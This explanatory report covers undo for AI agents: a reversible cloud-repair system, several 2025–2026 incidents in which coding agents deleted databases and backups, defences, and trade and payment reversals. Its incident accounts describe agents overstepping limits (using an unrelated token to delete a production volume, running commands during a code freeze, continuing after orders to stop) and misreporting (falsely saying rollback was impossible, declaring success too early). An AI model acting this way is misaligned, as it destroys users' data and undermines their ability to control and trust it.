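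To make undo possible, STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Before changing a Kubernetes resource, it saves the resource's settings. To undo the change, the undo agent has the platform restore those settings.

This undo restores particular resources instead of the whole system, so customers' later orders can stay in the database without being replayed. But it can't repair orders that a faulty program has corrupted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and interactions with outside systems remain difficult to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), for instance, classifies an urgent page to an engineer as irreversible.

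STRATUS also does not handle several agents making changes at the same time. If a human engineer changed the same setting as STRATUS during a repair, the undo could erase her change.

### Does undo help the agents?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the share of problems solved with GPT-4o.

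| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, agents solved one more problem with retries alone than with a single attempt, and another six with undo added. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one had left, which was often worse than the original failure. The agents needed several attempts at many problems and retried at least five times in more than 30% of them.

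On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the problems, STRATUS could clear the fault by restarting the affected programs, because the benchmark's fault generator no longer recognised the restarted programs. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work for real faults that persist after a restart, such as a wrong setting. The ITBench result is therefore weak evidence about both undo and STRATUS as a whole.

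The AIOpsLab result is more encouraging, but it comes from 13 problems and depends on the model's settings. When the researchers slightly increased the randomness of the model's output, the success rate fell from 69.2% to 51.3%. Retrying was also slow and expensive. The full system averaged 812 seconds and 88 cents per problem, compared with 223 seconds and 21 cents for the best competitor. An extra ten minutes may be a long time during an outage, although a human operator could easily need longer to sort out a failed repair.

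These tests used a model from 2024. Newer models may need fewer attempts, but they still make mistakes that a severity check could miss. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 tasks in keeping services running, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 65%. Common failures across the tested agents included repairs that didn't last and declaring success too early. STRATUS would keep a repair that later failed if the alerts cleared at first. The operator of a system like this should therefore keep the saved states for some time after the alerts clear, and have the agent check the service again before deleting them.

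## Agents that destroy version history and backups

Keeping saved states for longer doesn't help if the agent can delete them. An agent that works on a live service often has the same permissions as the person who runs it, which usually include deleting backups. In 2026, several users reported that an agent had deleted both their data and its backups.

### When one command deletes every copy

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroyed the original. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of losing its database in a given year, and each of its two backups has a 5% chance of failing when needed. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing everything is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 40,000. But if a fifth of database losses come from a command that also deletes both backups, the chance rises to about 1 in 500. Adding a third backup that the same command could delete would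 barely reduce it.

A copy can be lost along with the original if both are stored in the same place, or if one credential, such as a password or secret key, lets its holder delete both.

Backups also expire. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, offers daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for a month and monthly ones kept for three months. If an agent corrupts records and nobody notices for 40 days, every remaining daily and weekly backup will contain the error. The newest clean copy will be a monthly one, which may be up to a month older than the error. After about three months, no scheduled backup from before the error will remain.

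### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its production database was hosted on Railway. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

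1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the service for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway instructions, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
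4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume contained the production database. According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the request deleted those too. He says the deletion took nine seconds. The most recent backup he could recover was three months old.

Crane says Railway never warned him that a token for managing domains could also delete production data. The token had access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens were available but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

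When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its earlier action, though this one fits the sequence of events. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. That instruction was only text in its prompt, and neither the token nor Railway's API enforced it.

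The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Reports differ on whether the company recovered the missing three months of data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the data as permanently lost, as Crane's first post suggested, but Crane wrote that post before Railway had recovered anything. In a message that Sunday, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data were back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that the chief executive "got our data restored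 within 30 minutes" of finding out. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data".

Crane, the founder, and Railway, the hosting company, agree that Railway recovered the database. The main evidence that it recovered all the data is Railway's own statement. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained after the recovery, but Crane doesn't mention a gap in the later statements quoted in these reports.

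Railway had separate disaster backups at another site for events such as a data-centre failure. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane says Railway couldn't tell him for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible.

Other customers couldn't count on the same recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups.

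The hosting company also helped recover the data in an earlier case. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, where it would share infrastructure with his course platform, Tom's Hardware reports. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat live systems as safe to delete. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) that the agent wiped the course platform, including 2.5 years of student work, along with the automated snapshots. AWS staff helped him restore the database in about 24 hours, after he upgraded to a support plan that added 10% to his costs.

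### A rollback the agent said was impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not allowed to change anything without his permission. It still ran a command that wiped the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

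Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Lemkin's posts are the source for what the agent said about rollback, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion itself, called it unacceptable and said that the company had backups. Replit then started separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent building an application would no longer work on live data.

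A language model can describe a product's recovery features confidently without having checked them. A user who is wrongly told that recovery is impossible may rebuild the database by hand, or let the backups expire before trying to restore them. Being wrongly told that the data can be recovered is just as harmful if it leads her to let the agent continue. After a deletion, she should stop the agent, prevent further changes to the data, and ask the hosting company what it still has. The company's dashboard may also be wrong, as Crane discovered.

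An agent's report can also be accurate and useful. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes and hadn't restored them. It asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox. He later recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

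### Wrong addresses and failed backups

On 28 July 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal website. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The fullest account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), is based on one Reddit post by the developer.

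The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay the database's earlier changes in a disposable copy called a "shadow database". *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of each run without asking. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped the live database.

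This affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma rebuilt the tables from outdated instructions that left out two of them, so those two disappeared entirely. Backups restored only part of the content. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources.

The same mistake can happen without an agent. In *Production Data Loss* (May 2026), yura250292 reported wiping a production database with the same Prisma command and did not mention an agent. The database had no backup schedule, and its only backup was empty because it was made after the loss.

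AI's role is much less certain in the loss of a television edit. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described how the Swedish edition of *The Challenge* lost its finished season. The claim that an AI agent deleted it comes from anonymous sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server.

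The broadcaster, TV4, first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. It later said the cause was not an agent acting on its own, and finally said it was "the human factor" and "not AI", according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 confirmed that Mastiff's backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to start again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

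### What Git can recover

Git can recover many deleted versions, but only of work it has stored. A user edits the working files, stages the changes she wants in the next commit, and then commits them. Staging copies the changes into Git's store. Files she has never staged or committed are untracked. The commands below affect these stages differently.

| Action | What it removes | What may bring it back |
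|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Uncommitted changes to tracked files, and any commits the branch moves back past | The reflog for commits, Git's store for staged file contents, nothing in Git for unstaged changes |
| `git clean -fd` | Untracked files and folders, except ignored ones | Nothing in Git |
| `git clean -fdx` | The same, plus files Git has been told to ignore, such as local settings | Nothing in Git |
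| `git push --force` | Commits on the shared branch that the sender's version lacks | A colleague's copy, or the server if it hasn't yet deleted them |
| Deleting `.git` | All local commits, staged changes and the reflog | Another copy of the repository, for work that reached it |

The reflog is a local record of the commits that each branch has pointed to. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the branch's current version no longer includes the commit. A commit dropped by a hard reset therefore usually stays recoverable for at least 30 days. Git removes expired entries only when it runs a cleanup, so they may last longer. Once no branch, reflog entry or other reference leads to a commit, a cleanup can delete it, normally after a further two weeks.

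Suppose a developer makes a commit at 10:00 but doesn't push it. She stages an edit at 10:20, makes another at 10:30 without staging it, and writes some notes in an untracked file. An agent then tries to clean up by resetting the project to the version on the server and running `git clean -fd`. She can recover the 10:00 commit through the reflog. The contents of the file she staged at 10:20 are probably still in Git's object store, but without the filename. The 10:30 edit and the notes are gone unless her editor or a separate checkpoint saved them. If the agent also deletes the `.git` directory, she loses the commit and the staged edit too.

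The reflog doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately clears it. Running `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` and then `git gc --prune=now` immediately deletes the old entries and the unreachable commits. An agent trying to save disk space might run both. Git also doesn't copy the reflog to the server, so a new clone of the repository starts without it.

A forced push can remove other people's work from the shared branch. Suppose a colleague pushes two commits after the developer last updated her copy, and the developer's agent then force-pushes an older version. The developer's reflog has never listed those commits, but the colleague still has them. A safer option, `--force-with-lease`, refuses the push if the server's branch differs from the developer's latest record of it. But some editors update that record in the background, which can let the push through even though nobody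 has looked at the new commits.

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from his live project, along with most of its `.git` directory. He had asked the agent to make eleven repairs to copies of his files and leave the originals alone. All published accounts are based on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

Ten of the repairs went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project. That copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions (Windows folders that lead to another location), which pointed to the live project. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the existing program couldn't refresh the copy, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. The script had some protection for linked folders, but it still followed the junctions into the live project. It deleted 55,550 files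 in 103 seconds, only 7,332 of which it was supposed to delete.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script removed Git's stored objects, its references to commits and its logs, including the reflog. The index, Git's list of tracked files, survived, but it held only 7,221 file paths, not the files' contents. Claude Code's rewind couldn't restore the files either, because it doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands.

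The developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly, and many commenters said a copy there would have saved him. It would have restored the code and its history, but he would have needed to back up any untracked data separately. If that index covered the whole project, Git tracked at most 7,221 of its files. Some of the 48,218 deleted files were Git's own, and the others may have included untracked data.

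### Whether an interruption would have helped

Interrupting an agent can prevent a deletion only if a human recognises the danger before the command runs or the command is slow enough to stop partway.

| Case | Could an interruption have helped? |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, while the agent was looking for a token, but not after the request went out |
| Grigorev's course platform | Perhaps partly, since he noticed only after the deletion had begun |
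| Replit | Only before the database command ran |
| Opus 5 and Prisma | Only if the developer had noticed the live address before the command ran |
| 48,000 files | Partly, during the 103 seconds |
| Television edit | Unknown, because the cause is in dispute |
| Baude's notes | No, because he was at lunch |

In the PocketOS case, the clearest warning was the agent's search for a token. An agent repairing a staging environment had no good reason to use a key from an unrelated file. Someone watching the run closely could have stopped it at that point, but few people watch routine staging work that closely.

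The Prisma command would have been harder to catch, because `prisma migrate diff` sounds like a harmless comparison and only a single address made it dangerous. Even a user who had to approve the command might have let it through.

The cleanup script deleted about 540 files a second. If the developer had stopped it after 20 seconds, about four-fifths of the files would have survived, assuming a steady rate. But he expected the agent to delete files, so to stop it in time he would have needed to notice that it was deleting the wrong ones. The Git data might also have been among the first files deleted.

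In a case from August 2026, developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear temporary files. While testing the script's safeguards, the agent correctly identified his home directory as dangerous to delete, but it had reused a variable name, so its cleanup after the test deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped the process, "but not in time", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

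An agent may also keep running after a user tells it to stop. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages despite her orders to stop, according to 24 Канал's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Users therefore need a control that ends the agent's process whether or not the model follows instructions, though even that can't recall a request that a server has already received.

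### Defences and how they fail

The most direct defence is to keep backups in a separate account whose credentials are not on any machine the agent can use. The backup account should have permission to read and copy the production data, so the production system never needs a key that can change the backups. But in a small company, one person often administers both accounts from the same laptop. If the agent can read files on that laptop, it may find both keys.

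Narrower tokens also help. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, so they would keep an agent in staging away from production if the two were separate environments. Crane also wants tokens to limit which operations an agent can perform, so that a token for managing domains couldn't delete a volume anywhere.

Some tools now block destructive commands from agents. Railway requires a human to run its command for deleting files from a volume, and according to Madden, Prisma has blocked its most destructive commands since version 6.15 unless a human consents. These checks depend on recognising an agent, and they protect only the commands that include them. PocketOS's agent, for example, sent its request straight to Railway's API. Warnings are weaker still. Madden notes that the error messages of older database tools often named the option that would override the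 warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it.

Write-once storage rejects any attempt to change or delete a backup before a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service has a strict mode that even the account's owner can't override, and a looser one that lets users with special permission delete backups early. An agent with an administrator's credentials could get around the looser mode. The strict mode also blocks deletions that the company wants, such as erasing a customer's data at her request. Deleting the key to encrypted backups makes them useless, even though every file remains.

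Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a deletion before it takes effect. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours but carried out deletions made through its API immediately. It now applies the delay to both, and also delays the deletion of backups. According to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the customer restores a volume through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators.

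Forty-eight hours is short enough that if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody checks the service or their email until Monday, the data are gone. The delay also covers only the deletion of volumes, so it would not have helped in the Prisma case, where the database's contents were wiped but the database itself remained.

A Git hosting service such as GitHub can protect a branch against force-pushes and deletion. This protects shared history but not uncommitted or unpushed work. Protection usually covers only the branches the owner selects, and an agent with administrator access may be able to turn it off. If the rules allow direct pushes, an agent can still push a commit that deletes every file, but `git revert` can restore the files.

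All of these defences depend on backups that work, so the owner needs to try restoring one. Railway advises customers to keep a separate export of their database, partly because it is the easiest backup to test. A useful test loads the export into a new, empty database, compares the number of records with the original and runs the application on it. The test should use only the credentials that would remain if someone deleted the production account. The owner should also time the restore and repeat the test regularly, because a successful test shows only that the backup worked that day.

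## Cancelled trades and card chargebacks

A company can restore its own data from a backup, but it can't undo a sale that way. The buyer may already have resold what she bought, and she has little reason to return it. Stock exchanges and card networks handle this by letting a third party reverse some transactions even if one side objects. Stock markets are a useful comparison for agents because trading programs also make large mistakes faster than people can stop them.

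### How a US exchange cancels a trade

A US exchange can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous", meaning that it contains an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the choice of security. IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule* sets out the procedure at one exchange:

1. A broker that belongs to the exchange requests a review within 30 minutes of the trade. An ordinary investor has to go through a broker.
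2. The exchange notifies the other side, and can ask both for supporting information.
3. An official compares the trade with a reference price, normally the last sale on any US market before it.
4. The official decides, generally within 30 minutes of the request and at the latest by the start of regular trading the next day.
5. Either side then has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel made up of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a stand-in, and representatives of two uninvolved member firms. If the appeal fails, the firm that brought it pays $500.

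The table shows how far the price must be from the reference price before the exchange cancels the trade.

| Reference price or event | Regular hours | Before opening or after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last traded at $40, and a trading program buys 10,000 shares at $44 before the market opens. The price is 10% too high, so the broker can normally get the trade cancelled and avoid overpaying by $40,000. If the program had paid $43.90, the trade would stand and the broker would overpay by $39,000. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but both sides can work out within minutes whether the trade qualifies for cancellation.

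The definition mentions the wrong number of shares and the wrong security, but the thresholds measure only price. The rule therefore does little for someone whose agent makes one of these mistakes at a normal price. If a program buys 10,000 shares instead of 100 at the going rate, the trade stands, even though the error is obvious.

### 6 May 2010: a line drawn afterwards

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the disruption in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. As buyers withdrew, some automatic orders to sell at any available price reached placeholder bids of a cent, which nobody had expected to be used. One stock opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40.

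After the market closed on May 6, 2010, the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were that far off, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The exchanges usually cancelled trades that were 10% to 20% away from the reference price. This time they drew the line at 60%, so about 10,300 trades at prices between 30% and 60% below the 2:40 level stood. An investor who sold at 61% below got her shares back, but one who sold at 59% below did not. Schapiro later said, in *Opening Statement at CFTC-SEC Joint Advisory Committee Meeting*, that the process for choosing the line had been neither clear nor transparent.

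This uncertainty may have made the fall worse. *Written Statement of Leonard J. Amoruso* (Amoruso, 2010) gives the view of Knight Capital, a large trading firm where Amoruso was general counsel, that some firms might have hesitated to buy because the exchanges could later cancel their purchases. Suppose a firm buys 50,000 shares at $50 during the fall and sells them at $60 an hour later, expecting a profit of $500,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold shares it doesn't own, and replacing them at $62.50 leaves it with a loss of $125,000.

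Amoruso used Procter & Gamble as his example. The stock fell by 36% and the exchanges didn't cancel any trades in it, but a buyer couldn't have known at the time that the trades would stand. His statement is one firm's account, and it doesn't show how many buyers stayed away for this reason. Still, he identifies a real drawback of undo, because people who trade at a fair price need to know that nobody will cancel the trade later.

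In September 2010, the SEC approved fixed limits, including the 30% threshold for events that involve 20 or more stocks. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) defends cancelling a trade only when its price is so far from the market that the parties should have realized it might be an error. For example, someone who buys a $40 share for a cent has little basis for claiming that she relied on the trade.

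Four firms, including Knight, wanted the exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. The firm in the example would then keep its shares and not be left with only one of its two paired trades. It would still not know what it had paid until the exchange announced the corrected price. The SEC approved the new limits without waiting to settle this question.

### Knight Capital

Knight soon needed a reversal itself. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the problem to an update of the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that switched it on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete. On 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore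 kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion of unwanted sales, and lost over $460 million on them.

According to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC held to the rules adopted after May 2010. The New York Stock Exchange said it would cancel trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%.

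Most of Knight's trades were nowhere near that threshold. Its loss was about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions, and the SEC counted only 37 stocks in which Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Unlike the May 2010 trades, which were made at absurd prices, Knight's were wrong mainly in quantity, and the firms and investors on the other side had no reason to suspect an error.

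Cancelling all the trades would have shifted much of the loss to the traders who had dealt with Knight. Many had probably resold their shares or used the money by the time Knight found the fault. Noll (2010), testifying for the exchange company Nasdaq, had already linked the handling of cancelled trades to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. A firm that can cancel the trades its software errors cause has less reason to test its software. Schapiro also defended the outcome, saying in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that clear rules about which trades the exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty.

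Knight's staff had a chance to interrupt the trading. The firm's systems sent 97 emails about the disabled function before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits that applied, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop new orders. Before they had found the cause, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too.

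The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that the regulator had no concrete plan to change the rules on cancelling trades in response.

### From cancelling bad trades to preventing them

The exchanges later reduced their power to cancel trades. US markets now use price bands, which limit how far from a recent price a stock may trade and pause trading if the price stays at the limit. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) made trades inside the bands final during regular hours, with few exceptions. An exchange can still cancel, for example, trades that its own technical fault let through outside the bands or trades that took place after an official halt.

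A price band costs everyone less than a reversal because it stops a trade before anyone can rely on it. But like the cancellation thresholds, it doesn't catch unwanted trades at ordinary prices. Many of Knight's were of this kind, so it needed an automatic limit on the total size of its positions.

Where trades can still be reversed, the rules also limit how long an event can stay in dispute. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, covers trades made away from the exchanges. Because an event affecting many stocks may require "immediate finality", FINRA doesn't allow appeals against decisions it makes jointly with other market regulators. A firm that loses such a decision unfairly has less chance to correct it, but everyone else can resume trading knowing what they hold.

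### Nickel in London and bitcoin in Singapore

The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled trades that were not mistakes. On 8 March 2022, the price of nickel more than doubled within hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled every nickel trade since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It argued that its clearing house, which guarantees trades, would otherwise have had to demand almost $20 billion in extra security from members, and that several could have defaulted.

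Elliott Associates and Jane Street, which had both traded that morning, claimed about $456 million and $15 million respectively. The High Court in London rejected their claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The LME's rulebook let it cancel trades when it considered this appropriate, and the judges didn't limit that power to cases of error.

The courts decided whether the LME could lawfully cancel the trades, but not whether it had run its market well. In March 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate controls. Junior staff on duty overnight had loosened and then disabled the automatic price limits while the price was rising. The traders therefore lost their profits because of a crisis that better controls might have contained. The LME also had a stake in the decision to cancel, because the defaults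 it feared would have hit a clearing house in its own group.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, a cryptocurrency platform lost in court after reversing trades made at about 250 times the market rate. One night in April 2017, a fault cut Quoine, the Singapore platform, off from outside prices. Its software then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. Almost the only offers left were from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The two programs traded at that price, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

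Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract, because its terms described a completed order as irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. Since a program has no knowledge, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program, and found that he had not set the price to exploit such a mistake. Judge Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades.

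The dissent is closer to the SEC's reasoning about prices that put both sides on notice, and it seems easier to apply to AI agents. A language model can propose a price that no programmer chose or foresaw, so there may be no relevant intention to examine. The majority's approach still protects the platform's users, because the operator can't cancel or change a completed trade without a rule that allows it. The LME had such a rule, but Quoine had promised that completed trades would stand.

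### A chargeback, step by step

Card payments are much easier to reverse than trades. Suppose a customer pays $300 by credit card for a coat that never arrives, and the shop doesn't answer her messages. A chargeback then works roughly like this:

1. She reports the problem to the bank that issued her card. US law gives her 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the charge. The card networks often allow about 120 days.
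2. The bank matches her complaint to a permitted reason, such as fraud, a processing error or goods that didn't arrive. Regret is not one of them.
3. It sends the dispute through the card network and recovers the $300 from the shop's bank, which takes the money from the shop.
4. The shop accepts the loss or contests it with evidence, such as a delivery record. Under rules in force in the mid-2020s, Visa generally allowed 30 days for this and Mastercard 45.
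5. If the two banks still disagree, one of them can ask the network to decide. The loser pays the network's fees as well as the disputed amount.

US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The shop or the issuing bank bears the rest of the loss, depending partly on how the shop checked the buyer's identity. For an online purchase, the shop usually pays unless it used an approved extra identity check, in which case the loss generally moves to the issuing bank. This gives each of them a reason to prevent the kind of fraud it is best placed to detect.

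A chargeback is a form of compensation, since it returns the money but not the goods. If a shop sends a $300 coat and then loses a dispute over it, the shop loses both the coat and the $300. It normally also pays its own bank a fee for each dispute. Dishonest customers can exploit chargebacks, so Visa now lets shops answer some fraud claims by showing earlier, undisputed purchases from the same customer and device.

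The long chargeback window suits buyers, who may not discover for weeks that something is wrong. Shops can tolerate it because they usually sell each item once and can allow for some chargebacks in their prices. A window that long would not work on a stock exchange, where the same shares can change hands many times in a day.

### Payments that are final at once

Instant bank transfers reach the recipient within seconds and are normally final. A bank that sends a payment over FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank doesn't have to return it. Bitcoin has no operator that a sender could ask to return a payment.

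Final payments are useful to honest recipients. A seller who receives one can ship immediately, deal with strangers, and avoid holding money back for disputes. If the law made every transfer reversible for four months, sellers would have to wait to ship, charge more, or refuse risky customers.

Instant transfers in the UK remain final, but since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the victim can be reimbursed even if the fraudster has spent the money. The rule doesn't cover someone who sends money to the wrong account by mistake, and it doesn't clearly cover someone whose AI agent does.

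### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a user tells her shopping agent to find a waterproof coat for under $300, and it buys a $280 coat that is only water-resistant. The usual grounds for a chargeback would be hard to apply, because nobody stole her card, the shop delivered what it sold, and the price was normal.

US payment law doesn't clearly settle whether an agent's mistaken purchase counts as unauthorised. For credit cards, unauthorised use means use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the user did authorise the agent to shop. For debit cards and bank transfers, a payment generally counts as authorised if the consumer gave the means of payment to the person who made it. Both definitions were written with human helpers in mind. A bank could argue that the user is responsible for an agent's mistakes, much as she would be if she had lent her card to a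 careless friend.

The payment industry has concentrated on recording what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. If the user is present, she approves a cart that lists the exact items and price. If she is away, she signs an instruction beforehand that sets conditions such as a maximum price. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents their own payment credentials, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell approved agents from other bots.

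These records can settle some disputes quickly. If the user signed a limit of $300 and the agent spent $400, the agent violated her instructions. If she approved a cart containing the water-resistant coat, she will find it hard to claim that she didn't agree to it. Disputes over an instruction like "a good waterproof coat" are harder to settle, because the agent can misread it without breaking any numerical limit, and her signature proves only that she gave the instruction, not what she meant by it.

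A purchase could therefore be reversed if it contradicts a condition in the signed instruction that the shop was able to see. The shop would have had reason to suspect a mistake, as a trader would with a one-cent share price. Vaguer complaints would fall under the shop's ordinary returns policy. Neither the shop nor the agent's maker should decide, since each would save money by blaming the other, and card networks already have a procedure for such disputes.

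The cancellation window should depend on what the seller has done because of the order. A shop loses little if the user cancels an hour later, before it has packed the coat. A tailor who has already cut the cloth loses much more, as may a hotel that has turned away another guest. If an agent misreads a clear instruction and the user cancels after the seller has incurred such costs, the seller should keep enough of the payment to cover them. Charging those costs to the agent's maker would give it a reason to reduce such errors, while charging them to the user would give her a reason to write clearer instructions or approve the cart herself.

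## Whether users of checkpoints interrupt less

Nasdaq worried that firms would trade less carefully if they could have their mistaken trades cancelled. Checkpoints might have the same effect on people who use agents. They might also let careful users stop watching, because a bad result is easy to discard. Either effect should make people with checkpoints interrupt their agents less.

### What Anthropic measured

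The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The study analysed millions of interactions, drawn from whole Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 separate tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

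The estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible comes from the API sample. Claude classified each call from its context and couldn't always distinguish real work from a test. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many small edits. If an agent makes 200 edits and then emails a customer in every run, only about 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, even though every run includes an irreversible action.

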